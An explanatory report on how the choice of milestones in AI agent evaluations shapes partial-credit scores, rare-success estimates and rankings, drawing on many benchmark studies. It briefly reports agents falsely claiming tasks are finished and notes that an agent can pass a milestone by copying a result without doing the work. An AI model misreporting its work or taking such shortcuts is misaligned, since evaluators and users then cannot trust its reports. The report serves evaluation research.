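# Milestones in AI agent evaluation: how the choice of sub-tasks affects scores and opens shortcuts

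## What is a milestone-based evaluation, and why do evaluators use one?

In a milestone-based evaluation, an evaluator chooses intermediate results of a long task and scores an AI agent on the ones it reaches. The simpler alternative is to check only whether the agent finished. An agent here means a language model with software that lets it act over many steps, for instance by running commands, editing files or using a browser. Milestones became common because agents now attempt jobs that take a person hours, and evaluators learn very little from a single pass or fail at the end. Evaluators also use the terms "checkpoints", "sub-goals" and "steps", mostly to mean the same thing.

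### A running example

In an ordinary office task, an agent might be told to find the March file on a shared drive of company sales spreadsheets, add up the sales of the four regions and email the total to the finance manager. The drive also contains the February file and an unfinished draft for March. The correct figures are 41,200, 38,900, 27,500 and 52,400, which total 160,000.

The agent lists the folder, opens a file, reads a column, runs a small calculation and writes an email. The attempt's trajectory is the full record of these actions and of what the agent observed after each one. A verifier, which can be a program, another model or a person, then decides whether the attempt succeeded. For this task, a short program is enough. It searches the mail server for a message to the finance manager that contains 160,000.

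An agent's report that it has finished a task can be wrong, so evaluators check the outcome. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of an agent that ends by saying it has booked a flight. The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models on 77 command-line tasks with a three-hour limit, and the fastest models often claimed to be finished long before they were.

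The end-to-end success rate is the share of attempts, run from the original start, that complete the whole task. An evaluator who wants to know more than that can write down some milestones:

| Milestone | The verifier passes it if |
|---|---|
| 1. Find | the agent opened the final March file |
| 2. Extract | a working file holds the four regional figures |
| 3. Compute | the working file also holds the total, 160,000 |
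| 4. Send | the mail server holds a message with that total to the finance manager |

The work between one milestone and the next is a sub-task. The complete set, with its order, weights and pass conditions, is a decomposition of the task. The instruction doesn't require this particular decomposition, so another evaluator might merge the second and third milestones, or add a fifth for a correct subject line.

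### What pass or fail leaves out

Pass-or-fail scoring works well when an agent succeeds fairly often, because an evaluator can run the task twenty times and count the successes. This becomes difficult when success is rare. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the evaluator needs 1/p attempts on average to see one success, which is two attempts when p is 1/2 and a thousand when p is 1/1,000.

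Suppose the evaluator can run only ten attempts per agent. An agent with a 1% success rate will fail all ten with probability 0.90, and an agent with a 0.1% success rate will do so with probability 0.99. The first agent is ten times as likely to succeed on each attempt, but both will usually score zero. Ten failures do not even establish that success is rare, since an agent that succeeds a quarter of the time will still fail all ten attempts about 6% of the time.

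Running more attempts quickly gets expensive. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs agents on simulated computer networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one long run at roughly $85 for two of Anthropic's Claude models. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, one expected success would cost about $85,000, and a single success would still give a very unreliable estimate of the rate.

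A row of zeros is also ambiguous. According to Anthropic, when a modern model scores 0% over many attempts, the most common reason is a broken task, not an incapable agent. Even when the task is sound, zeros can hide progress. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, that attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. The best single run completed 22 steps, so all seven models score zero if only the full attack counts as a pass. But with the same limit on how much text the model could process, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for the oldest model to 9.8 for the newest.

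### Partial credit

Counting steps in this way is the first and most common use of milestones. A partial-credit score is a weighted sum. In words: take the weight of every milestone the agent passed and add the weights up. In symbols, for a task with K milestones,

S = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w_K m_K

where mᵢ is 1 if the agent passed milestone i and 0 if it did not, and the weights w add up to 1. With four equal weights, an agent that works out the sales total correctly and then emails it to the wrong person scores 0.75. The AISI step count has the same form, with 32 equal weights, so an average of 9.8 steps is a score of about 0.31.

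*AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is an early example of milestone-based evaluation. It scores an agent by the largest share of hand-labelled sub-goals the agent has satisfied at any point, because a success rate counts a nearly complete attempt and a barely started one as the same failure.

*Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (Qin, Yin and Wang, 2026) examines three runs of a sales-analysis task similar to the running example. The task's official verifier had failed all three, but a checklist of nine requirements separated them: the runs satisfied three, five and nine. The third run's log supported every item, yet the verifier had rejected the file the run saved. The checklist alone would have given that run a perfect 1.0, so Qin and colleagues add the official verdict as a tenth item, which makes the three scores 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. That seems sensible,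 but it means that only an item the evaluators chose to add kept a failed run from getting full marks.

Most recent benchmarks for long tasks report a partial score based on milestones. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) consists of 108 computer-use tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Each task has an average of 27.25 checkpoints, which the verifier applies to the final state in no fixed order. The first version used only pass or fail, which its developers found too coarse for tasks this long. The best agent tested completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned a partial score of 54.8%. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), which tests web agents on gathering and presenting knowledge, reports three partial scores alongside the success rate. The partial scores use the same checks but give different weight to the more complicated checkpoints.

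Pass-or-fail and milestone scores can differ widely. On 30 of the tasks that Li and colleagues set, where an agent must rebuild a program from examples of its behaviour, the average score was 0.221 under pass or fail and 0.653 with credit for intermediate stages. They interpret the difference as useful work that pass-or-fail scoring doesn't count. Much of it probably is, but the gap alone cannot establish that, because a few very easy early milestones would produce the same gap.

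### Estimating a rare success rate

Partial credit measures how far an agent got, but for some tasks people need to know how likely the agent is to finish. For example, before releasing a model, a developer may want to know whether it could acquire resources or set up its own infrastructure without help. Even a 1/1,000 chance of success per attempt matters a good deal if someone can make thousands of attempts.

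Here evaluators multiply instead of adding. The milestone product estimate is, in words, the chance of passing the first milestone, times the chance of passing the second once the first is done, and so on to the last. In symbols,

P ≈ q₁ × q₂ × … × q_K

where qᵢ is the probability of passing milestone i given that the agent has passed all the earlier ones. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, give the smallest possible case: an agent with a 90% chance at the first stage and an 80% chance at the second should finish 72% of the time.

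The method comes from a 2024 paper by Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind. According to *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026), they divided a task into ordered milestones and ran the agent a few times from a prepared state at the start of each. A prepared state is a starting point that the evaluator sets up as if the agent had already passed every earlier milestone. To test the third milestone of the sales task, the evaluator puts the right file and the four correct figures into the working folder and lets the agent continue from there.

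Testing milestones separately can require far fewer and shorter runs. If a weak agent passes the four milestones of the sales task with probabilities 1/2, 1/5, 1/10 and 1/10, its chance of completing the whole task is their product, 1/1,000. It would need a thousand complete attempts, on average, to succeed once. Passing each milestone once would take an average of 2 + 5 + 10 + 10 = 27 short runs, and a few hundred more would be enough to estimate all four rates reasonably well.

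This calculation is exact if every successful run must pass all the milestones in order and each q is the agent's real chance of passing at that point in a real run. It becomes an estimate when the evaluator instead measures q from a prepared state, which may be tidier than anything the agent would have produced, or different in other ways. Sometimes every run at every milestone fails, a result that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call a clean sheet. Multiplying the observed pass rates then gives zero, but the true success rate may be higher, so the evaluator has to work out how high it could be given the failures.

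### Finding where an agent fails

The third use of milestones is to show where an attempt failed. Suppose the company in the running example wants to know whether its agent can add. A run that fails because the agent opened the February file is no evidence about addition. To measure addition, the company can calculate the share of correct totals among the runs in which the agent found the right figures.

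Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a method around this point in *Beyond End-to-End Success*. In their main task, an agent has to read a generated value, carry out 2, 8 or 20 intermediate actions, depending on the version, and then use the value again. Judged by final results, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash looked bad at remembering and reusing the value, but the milestones suggested otherwise. Many of the failed runs had ended before the model saw the value, and when it did see the value, it usually finished the task.

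To test that reading, Shao and colleagues gave the agent either a hint about the early stage only or a neutral message of the same length, across 92 matched versions of the task. The agent reached the value in 95.4% of runs with the hint and 65.5% with the neutral message, so the early stage was a bottleneck for that model. When they repeated the experiment with the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, the same hint had the opposite effect, and reaching the value no longer reliably predicted success. A diagnosis like this applies to one model on one task and can stop being true with the next release.

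The hint provided information that the milestones could not, because a milestone record shows where an agent failed but not why. AISI found that GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of the 32-step network and then stalled. AISI noted that the curve of completed steps cannot show whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

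Peng and colleagues distinguish two purposes that these uses tend to blur. A deployment benchmark tests whether the complete system succeeds under realistic conditions, while a diagnostic benchmark is used to explain its failures. They complain that people often read deployment results as if they were diagnostic.

### Where the steps come from

Milestones matter less once agents can finish the whole task. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the 32-step network in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. At those rates, counting completions is informative enough. But evaluators build harder tests once agents succeed, and completion counts are again uninformative for models that cannot yet pass them.

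According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved AISI's next network, Zero Energy, in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Those failures don't show how close the older model came. There was also no ready-made chain of steps to count, because AISI had planted no attack path in the network and had given the agents a single final objective.

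Someone has to divide the task into steps, and Peng and colleagues point out that the number of stages depends on this division rather than on the task itself. The choice affects the score. The best run in AISI's study of seven models passed 22 of 32 steps, or 69%, yet AISI equates those steps with roughly 6 of the 14 hours that a human expert would need, or 43%. An agent can also pass a step without doing the work. In the sales task, it might find 160,000 in an old email, copy it into the working file, and get credit for computing a total it never computed.

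Anyone reading a milestone score therefore needs to know who chose the milestones and whether passing one shows what the evaluator says it shows.

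## Who decides where the milestones go, and how much do they disagree?

The people who build a benchmark usually choose its milestones, often starting from a single known solution. Researchers have decent data on how often judges disagree about whether an agent met a milestone, but very little on how often designers disagree about which milestones to write.

### Six choices

Anyone who splits a task into milestones makes six choices, sometimes without noticing:

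- How many milestones the task has.
- Where each one ends. In the sales task, "find" could end when the agent opens the March file, or when it names that file as the final version.
- Whether order matters. A milestone may count only after the earlier ones, or at any point in the run.
- What weight each one carries.
- What evidence counts. A verifier can read the log of the agent's actions, inspect the files and messages it left behind, or do both.
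- What the next sub-task starts from, if the evaluator tests sub-tasks separately.

Benchmarks differ a lot in how closely they space milestones. OSWorld 2.0 has roughly one checkpoint for every three and a half minutes of skilled human work, while AISI's 32-step network has one step for about every 26 minutes.

In the running example, a company that wants to know where its agent goes wrong might choose the first design below, while a finance manager who only wants the right number might prefer the second.

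| Choice | Design for finding faults | Design for judging the result |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Four: find, extract, compute, send | Two: draft, deliver |
| Where each ends | The agent has opened the March file; saved the four figures; saved the total; sent the message | Some message, draft or sent, contains 160,000; the finance manager has that message |
| Order | A milestone counts only if all earlier ones passed | Any order |
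| Weights | 0.25 each | 0.3 and 0.7 |
| Evidence | The agent's log, its working files and the mail server | The mail server only |
| Start of the next sub-task | A clean folder with the correct file and figures | The draft that an earlier run left in the mailbox |

Suppose an agent opens the right file, adds up the figures without saving any of them, and emails the correct total to the finance manager. It has done everything the instruction asked. The second design gives it 1.0, but the first gives it 0.25, because without a saved working file the agent fails the second milestone and can't get credit for the two after it.

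Where to put milestones also depends on whether the sub-tasks will be tested separately. If "extract" ends with a saved file, an evaluator can easily set up the next sub-task by supplying that file. If it ends once the agent has read the figures, the result exists only in the agent's history, and the evaluator has to write that history. So a designer who plans to test sub-tasks separately has a reason to prefer milestones that produce a file, even where a capable agent would skip it.

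### Where real decompositions come from

Milestones often come from published solutions. Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, tested agents on ten "capture the flag" challenges, exercises in which an attacker breaks into a practice machine to find a hidden piece of text. Hobbyists post walk-throughs of these challenges, and the team turned each walk-through into a list of pass-or-fail checkpoints for their benchmark, DeepRed. Each checkpoint is an outcome, such as recovering a password or gaining command-line access, and the agent may use any tool to achieve it.

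Basing milestones on a walk-through takes little work and keeps them close to a solution that worked. But the milestones then depend on what the writer did and chose to mention. Al-Kaswan and colleagues acknowledge that a write-up can leave out steps, merge several actions into one, or describe only one of several workable routes. When a challenge has more than one route, they recommend a separate sequence of checkpoints for each, but they treat all ten of their challenges as having a single route and report seeing no exceptions.

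That last observation is weaker than it sounds, because agents that seldom reach the later stages have few chances to reveal another way through them. The best agent completed 35% of the checkpoints on average, and in preliminary tests no agent fully solved any of the ten challenges. The team also included only challenges with a public write-up and identifiable intermediate stages, so the benchmark leaves out tasks that are hard to divide.

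Other designers divide tasks by hand. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes RealMobile, a set of 100 tasks that agents carry out in ordinary apps on real phones. Each task typically has 3 to 6 equally weighted sub-goals. The developers chose this number to balance precision against annotation effort, which is considerable because experts have to turn every sub-goal into a rule that a program can check against the phone's screen.

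A language model drafted the sub-goals and experts then checked and refined them, although the developers call this decomposition manual. The developers had already recorded correct runs of each task and collected successful and failed attempts by several agents, so the sub-goals reflect known solutions as well as the model's draft and the experts' corrections. An expert who edits a draft may well keep divisions that they would not have made from scratch.

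Equal weights give odd results when the sub-goals are unequal. In one RealMobile task, the user wants three songs from a playlist on the social app Xiaohongshu added to their favourites in QQ Music. The four sub-goals are to find the playlist, open QQ Music, search for three songs there, and have those songs match the playlist. Opening QQ Music earns as much credit as finding the playlist, and none of the sub-goals, as worded, requires the songs to be added to the favourites.

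RealMobile allows for some variation between runs. If a task includes giving a video a "coin", a kind of tip, the agent gets full credit either for giving one or for confirming that the account has no coins. Some rules require actions in a particular order. Each task can also have veto conditions, such as sending a message to the wrong person, which reduce the whole score to zero. A veto reflects the designer's judgement that one error outweighs everything else the agent did, and another designer might only withhold the points for that step.

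In *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows*, a master's dissertation, Milsom (2025) argues explicitly for more milestones per task. The dissertation extends TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a simulated software firm, with 12 tasks for a wealth manager's assistant, each in two versions. Many of the original benchmark's tasks have fewer than three checkpoints, each worth a lot of points. Milsom argues that this hides whether a run failed at getting the data, doing the calculation or delivering the result, and that it makes scores vary more from run to run. The new tasks have three to five checkpoints each.

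Milsom gives the checkpoints different weights. A task that asks for a client's net worth gives one point for reading the right inputs, one for correct totals, and two for saving a file with the exact name and wording requested, so half the credit depends on delivery. Agents can pass the checkpoints in any order. In tasks that depend on a final deliverable, a correct one also earns credit for the earlier steps, even if the log contains no trace of them. Under that rule, the agent that never saved a working file in the sales task would get full marks. The rule is based on the assumption that a correct result is good evidence of the work behind it.

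A model can also choose the milestones after the run. *OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that judges agents operating phones, computers and websites, mainly so that developers can train agents on its verdicts. One model reads the finished trajectory and picks out key steps, noting for each what should have changed and why the task needs it. A second model compares the screenshots before and after each of those steps. A third checks for missing or lenient milestones and sends the list back for revision, and a fourth then judges the whole run a success or a failure.

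Because the milestones come from the run itself, an unusual but legitimate route gets milestones that fit it. But two attempts at the same task can get different lists, so comparing a score of "three of four milestones" across runs means little. Li, Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by not reporting the share of milestones reached.

A list based on what the agent did may also omit what it should have done. If the agent totals the February sales, the first model might select "opened a sales file" and "computed a total" but include no milestone for the month. The reviewing model is meant to catch such gaps. On 1,409 runs, the system's verdicts averaged 7.7 percentage points more accurate than those of ZeroGUI, a simpler method that shows a model only the end of the run. That figure measures the accuracy of the final verdict and provides little evidence about whether the milestones were the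 right ones.

### Disagreement over whether a milestone was met

Two evaluators can score the same run differently because they wrote different milestones or because they read the same milestone differently. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, use a social science framework that separates debates about what to measure from debates about how to measure it. They asked blind and low-vision people in the UK and residents of two Indian states to help decide what an appropriate picture of their cultural objects should show, and treated the automatic scoring of pictures as a separate problem. In the sales task, evaluators who disagree about whether "extract" should be a milestone disagree about what to measure, while those who disagree about whether a file with figures rounded to the nearest thousand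 passes it disagree about how to measure it.

People who share a written list of milestones tend to agree on how to apply it. Al-Kaswan and colleagues had two of four human raters independently mark each of 60 runs against the checkpoints. The average Cohen's kappa between pairs of raters was 0.78, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Raters often spent several hours on each of their first runs, so this agreement comes from people who had studied the challenges closely.

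Models did worse, and their results varied more. In the same study, one model summarised each log and a second used the summary to mark the checkpoints. The best pairing reached a kappa of 0.72 with the human raters, but every pairing that used Grok 4.1 Fast for the summaries had a kappa below zero. A poor summary can leave out evidence that the second model needs.

Agreement also depends on the kind of criterion. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents a framework for scoring text against written criteria. It compares two model judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on research reports written by three AI systems. Both judges applied the same 931 criteria to each system, and they disagreed on 600 of the 2,793 resulting pairs of judgements.

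| Type of criterion | Pairs of judgements | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative | 30 | 36.7% |
| Critical analysis | 513 | 27.9% |
| Mention of a point | 1,107 | 21.5% |
| Explanation | 2,061 | 21.1% |
| Comparison | 597 | 19.8% |
| Enumeration | 27 | 14.8% |
| Depth | 84 | 14.3% |
| All criteria | 2,793 | 21.5% |

Rao and Callison-Burch sorted the criteria by keyword, and one criterion can belong to several types. The quantitative row has only ten criteria, so its high rate may be due to chance. The figure for critical analysis is more reliable, and it makes sense that judges disagree more about whether a report assesses a method's weaknesses well than about whether it lists them. Milestones for agents often concern something a program can look up, such as a message on a mail server, so they should leave less room for disagreement.

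These disagreements are between two models, so they don't show how much people would disagree. In 75% of them, Gemini passed the criterion and Claude failed it, which suggests that Gemini was simply more lenient. Both judges ranked the three systems in the same order overall, but they agreed on the full order for only 15 of the 65 research questions.

### Disagreement over which milestones to write

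No published study appears to have asked independent teams to divide the same agent task into sub-tasks and compared the results. The annotation guide for *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark that rates computer-use agents step by step, divides the job of adding a slide to a presentation into four sub-goals and calls this "one valid decomposition", implying that there are others. A reviewer labels the agent's steps without seeing the first annotator's labels, and the task goes back for rework if the two disagree on more than 5% of the steps. The guide sets no limit on how much two people's lists of sub-goals may differ.

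The closest evidence comes from written criteria for judging chatbot answers. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has 1,147 pairs of answers, each with a known human preference, and a short list of yes-or-no criteria that experts wrote for each question. For a random sample of 100 pairs, two people chose the better answer using either the experts' criteria or criteria written by Google's Gemini. Gemini did the same task for comparison.

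| Who judged | With human-written criteria | With Gemini's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% correct | 61% correct |
| Gemini | 83% correct | 54% correct |

On these questions, the choice of criteria affected scores far more than who applied them. Replacing the human judges with Gemini lowered scores by 7 to 9 percentage points, while replacing the human criteria with Gemini's lowered them by about 30. Guessing would score about 50%.

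In one case, a user asks for a program that converts any database query from one language to another, which isn't realistic. The experts' criteria require the answer to acknowledge this and define a smaller scope. The model-written criteria call for particular software libraries and require full coverage, so a judge who follows them rejects the honest answer. More generally, Zhang and colleagues tested five methods of generating criteria automatically, and the generated criteria covered only 26% to 54% of the points in the experts' lists.

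The study doesn't test whether two human designers would agree with each other. Two experts drafted each list independently, and a senior reviewer merged the drafts, keeping the points of consensus and removing subjective or ambiguous ones. This is sensible quality control, but it removes the disagreement of interest here, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the drafts matched. The pairs were also unusual, because the team had favoured cases in which the worse answer looked better on the surface.

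*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) measured how much scores vary between different lists of criteria for the same task, and how much they vary when a judge reuses the same list. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three separate lists for each of 100 coding tasks. A judge then scored four proposed code changes per task, five times with each list. Repeated scores under the same list had an average standard deviation of 0.020. The average scores under the three lists had a standard deviation of 0.081, about four times as much.

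Judging noise can explain very little of that larger spread. If the five scores vary independently, the noise in their average is about 0.020/√5, or 0.009. The rest of the spread comes from differences between the lists, even though the same model wrote all three from the same instructions. Human designers with different jobs and purposes would probably differ more, although they might also share a clearer idea of what matters.

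The three lists were almost equally good on average. The chance that a list ranked a good change above a bad one was 0.84 for two of them and 0.82 for the third. But their success on individual tasks correlated only moderately, at 0.58 to 0.74, so a list that worked well on one task could do worse than the others on another.

Designers can also disagree about where a stage begins and ends. *BenchTrace* (2026), a test of how well agents reflect on their mistakes, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to mark the steps where agents went wrong. Two marked stretches counted as the same failure if at least half of their combined steps were in both. Across six kinds of task, the agreement score (F1) ranged from 0.51 to 0.73, where 1 would mean that every failure marked by either model matched one marked by the other. Both models started from the same rough draft, which probably helped them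 agree. Marking failures differs from choosing milestones, but both require deciding where part of a long run begins and ends.

People divided jobs into sub-tasks long before AI agents existed. Human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, has a standard method called hierarchical task analysis, which engineers first used to train operators in steel and petrochemical plants. The analyst states the overall goal of a job, splits it into sub-goals, and splits those again. In *Hierarchical task analysis*, Annett (2003) describes this as continuing "to any desired level of detail", so the analyst decides where to stop. AHRQ's *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, a guide from the US government's health-research agency, tells analysts to define the purpose of the analysis first.

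A traditional stopping rule is to keep dividing a sub-task while P × C is too high, where P is the probability that someone will fail at it and C is the cost of that failure. In the sales task, opening the shared drive rarely goes wrong and needs no further division. Choosing the unfinished March draft over the final file is a more likely and more serious mistake, so under this rule it would get its own milestone. Two analysts could still estimate P and C differently, and for AI agents P changes with every new model.

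The method isn't easy to apply, even with training or experience. Psychologists gave the same task descriptions to 36 novices and eight experienced analysts. The novices at first scored low on every criterion for a good analysis. Training improved some of their scores but left others well below 100%, and the experienced analysts also did poorly on some criteria. The scores measure how well each person followed the method's rules. Two people could both follow the rules and still divide the job differently, so the scores don't measure how often people chose the same sub-goals.

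Nuclear safety has a similar gap. *Task decomposition in human reliability analysis*, a conference paper, describes two ways to list the human errors that could contribute to an accident. Engineers can start from equipment faults and work down to the human actions behind them, or start from the operators' tasks and work up to the errors that matter. Ideally both would produce the same list, but according to the paper, researchers have not carefully studied how the two approaches fit together. Milestone designers can also work in either direction. They can start from the final email and ask what it depends on, or read the agent's log and mark the steps that mattered.

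## How does the choice of milestones change a partial-credit score?

Adding, moving or reweighting milestones can raise or lower an agent's partial-credit score, and can reverse the order of two agents, without anyone running either agent again. For a single attempt, the score is the total weight of the milestones the agent passed. Averaged over many attempts, it becomes

average S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K

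where pᵢ is the share of attempts that pass milestone i. The agent's behaviour determines the pass rates p. The designer determines the weights w, and also which pass rates appear in the sum at all.

### Splitting a sub-task

Suppose the designer of the sales task replaces the "extract" milestone with four milestones, one for each region's figure. The task now has seven milestones worth 1/7 each, instead of four worth 0.25 each. Extraction rises from 25% of the score to 57%, while sending the email drops from 25% to 14%. An agent that always copies the figures correctly but adds them up wrongly now scores 0.71 instead of 0.50. In general, splitting one of K equally weighted milestones into r equally weighted milestones raises that sub-task's share of the score from 1/K to r/(K + r − 1).

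The obvious correction is to divide the old weight among the new milestones, so that each region's figure is worth 0.25/4, or 0.0625, and extraction keeps its 25% share. The split still changes some scores, because an agent that reads three of the four figures correctly now earns 0.1875 for extraction instead of nothing.

*MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) applies this correction to 101 tasks in which agents build financial spreadsheets from scratch. Its 129 criteria fall into 12 categories, and each category has a fixed share of the score however many criteria it contains. Formatting has 36 criteria and accuracy has three, so if all criteria had equal weight, formatting would be worth 28% of the score and accuracy 2%. The fixed shares are 9.5% for formatting and 19% for accuracy. Within a category, a criterion counts for more if the team's finance experts rated it more important,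 on a scale of 1, 2, 5 or 12. The experts set both the category shares and the importance ratings by judgement.

Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, measured how splitting criteria affects scores when the total points stay the same. They used criteria that physicians had written for grading chatbots' answers to medical questions. Some combine several requirements into one item, either as "all of the following" or "at least one of the following". They split each combined item into equally weighted parts and had the same model regrade the same answers.

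Splitting the two kinds of bundle moved scores in opposite directions, as expected. On one benchmark, splitting the "all of" items raised scores by 18.9 percentage points in the conversations that contained them, because answers could earn part of the points. Splitting the "at least one of" items lowered scores by 8 to 16 points in the affected conversations, because a single match earned only a fraction of the points. Over the whole benchmark, the two effects partly cancelled out. With all bundles split, the average scores of six models fell by 0.6 to 2.9 points, and the models' ranking did not change.

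These were chatbot answers, not agent runs, and the models' ranking stayed the same because every score moved in the same direction by a similar amount. Dixit and Hosseini also point out that a changed score does not mean the original rule was wrong. In one task in RealMobile, a phone benchmark, an agent may either give a video a coin or confirm that the account has none. If that condition were split in two, every agent would lose half the credit for making a choice the task allows.

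### Two agents that change places

Splitting can do more than shift everyone's score. Take a task with ten steps in a fixed order. Agent A always stops after step 5. Agent B finishes the task in 40% of its runs and stops after step 2 in the other 60%. Three designers each choose a set of equally weighted milestones:

| Milestones | Agent A | Agent B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 0.50 | 0.52 | B, narrowly |
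| After steps 5 and 10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | A |
| After steps 2 and 10 | 0.50 | 0.70 | B, clearly |

Agent A passes half the milestones under all three designs. Agent B finishes 40% of its runs, which score 1 each, and stops after step 2 in the other 60%. Each unfinished run scores 0.2 under the first design, 0 under the second and 0.5 under the third, so B's overall scores are 0.52, 0.40 and 0.70.

All three designs seem reasonable, and they score the same runs. Which agent is better depends on what the user needs. If half-finished work is worthless, B is better, because A never finishes. A may be better if a person can take over after step 5, since it reliably gets that far.

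The reversal is easier to see from how often each agent reaches each step:

| Steps | Agent A gets this far | Agent B gets this far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 to 5 | 100% | 40% |
| 6 to 10 | 0% | 40% |

A scores 0.6 more than B on a milestone after step 3, 4 or 5, B scores 0.4 more than A on one after any later step, and they score the same on one after step 1 or 2. With a milestone after each of the ten steps, A gains 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 and B gains 5 × 0.4 = 2.0, so B leads by 0.2 milestones out of ten, or 0.02 in partial-credit score.

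### When the order cannot change

When a task is a fixed chain of steps, two agents keep the same order under every choice of milestones only if one is at least as likely as the other to reach each point in the chain. Statisticians call this condition first-order stochastic dominance.

If one agent is at least as likely as another to reach every depth, each pass rate in its weighted sum is at least as high as the other agent's, so no choice of milestone positions or positive weights can put it behind. If each agent is more likely than the other to reach some depth, a designer who is free to choose the weights can rank either agent first by putting nearly all the weight on a depth where that agent leads. Some of these reversals become impossible with equal weights and a compulsory milestone at the end.

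The choice of milestones can change the size of an agent's measured lead even when it cannot change which agent is ahead. Suppose agent C finishes half its runs and stops after step 3 in the rest. C is at least as likely as B to reach each step, so no choice of milestones can put B ahead. C scores 0.65, 0.50 and 0.75 under the three designs, which puts it ahead of B by 0.13, 0.10 and 0.05.

In AISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 on a simulated attack, GLM kept pace up to step 11 and then stalled. This looks like a case of dominance. Scoring early milestones would give a tie and scoring later ones would put Claude ahead, but no set of milestones would put GLM clearly ahead.

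When agents can pass milestones in any order, the same reasoning applies to the kinds of milestone rather than their depth. *MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on Apple computers and sorted the checkpoints of 140 multi-application tasks into five types. Two of the agents have different strengths. One is Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, software that gives a model command-line access and a library of ready-made skills. The other is GPT-5.4 with only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard.

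| Type of checkpoint | Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw | GPT-5.4 with screen and mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up outside information | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| State of an application | 77.2% | 70.7% |
| Correct content | 80.6% | 56.1% |
| File operations | 90.7% | 97.7% |
| System settings | 60.0% | 90.0% |
| Reported overall score | 75.0% | 64.1% |

Claude leads by 10.9 points overall. A plain average of the five checkpoint types would give Claude 76.8% and GPT-5.4 73.9%, cutting the lead to about 3 points, and a benchmark made up mostly of file operations and system settings would put GPT-5.4 ahead. Neither agent scores higher on every type, so the overall ranking depends on how many checkpoints of each type the tasks contain.

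### The same runs under three formulas

KNOWS, the benchmark in *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, shows what grouping does to real scores. Each of its 110 tasks ends in a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. A task has about six checkpoints on average, and these contain about 25 individual checks, which the benchmark calls evaluation steps. Its three partial scores differ in how they combine the results:

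- *Whole checkpoints*: the share of checkpoints in which the agent passed every step.
- *Checkpoint fractions*: the share of steps passed within each checkpoint, averaged over the checkpoints.
- *Single steps*: the share of all steps passed, ignoring the checkpoints.

In one task, an agent has to prepare a slide deck on the history of video games for schoolchildren. The checkpoints cover the title slide (6 steps), the content slides (8), the summary slide (4) and the pictures (4). An agent that makes perfect title and summary slides and nothing else scores 0.50 if only fully completed checkpoints count, 0.50 if the score is the average of the fractions completed in each checkpoint, and 0.45 if it is the fraction of all steps completed. An agent that builds the full deck but gets one step wrong in each checkpoint scores 0, 0.80 and 0.82. Only the first formula ranks the first agent higher,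 because it merges several small milestones into one that the agent must get entirely right.

Here are the overall scores, in percent, for seven combinations of model and software. "Text only" means the model read a text description of each web page and saw no screenshots. Comet and ChatGPT Atlas are commercial browsers with built-in agents.

| Agent | Whole checkpoints | Checkpoint fractions | Single steps |
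|---|---|---|---|
| Comet, using Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.4 | 70.0 | 64.7 |
| GPT-5.5, with screenshots | 21.8 | 49.5 | 46.7 |
| ChatGPT Atlas | 21.6 | 45.4 | 40.6 |
| GPT-5.5, text only | 20.6 | 41.9 | 38.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with screenshots | 16.7 | 42.5 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, text only | 12.6 | 31.1 | 26.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, text only | 6.4 | 17.0 | 13.6 |

The choice of formula changes the scores a great deal but hardly changes the ranking. Comet gets either a third or more than two thirds of the available credit, depending on the formula. The only agents that swap places are text-only GPT-5.5 and Claude with screenshots, and the gaps between them under the two looser formulas are about one point, which could easily be chance.

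The gaps between agents' scores vary more than their ranking suggests. GPT-5.5 with screenshots and ChatGPT Atlas are practically tied when scored on whole checkpoints but 6 points apart on single steps. On the 25 tasks that produce documents, Atlas is a point ahead of Claude with screenshots on whole checkpoints but 8 points behind on single steps.

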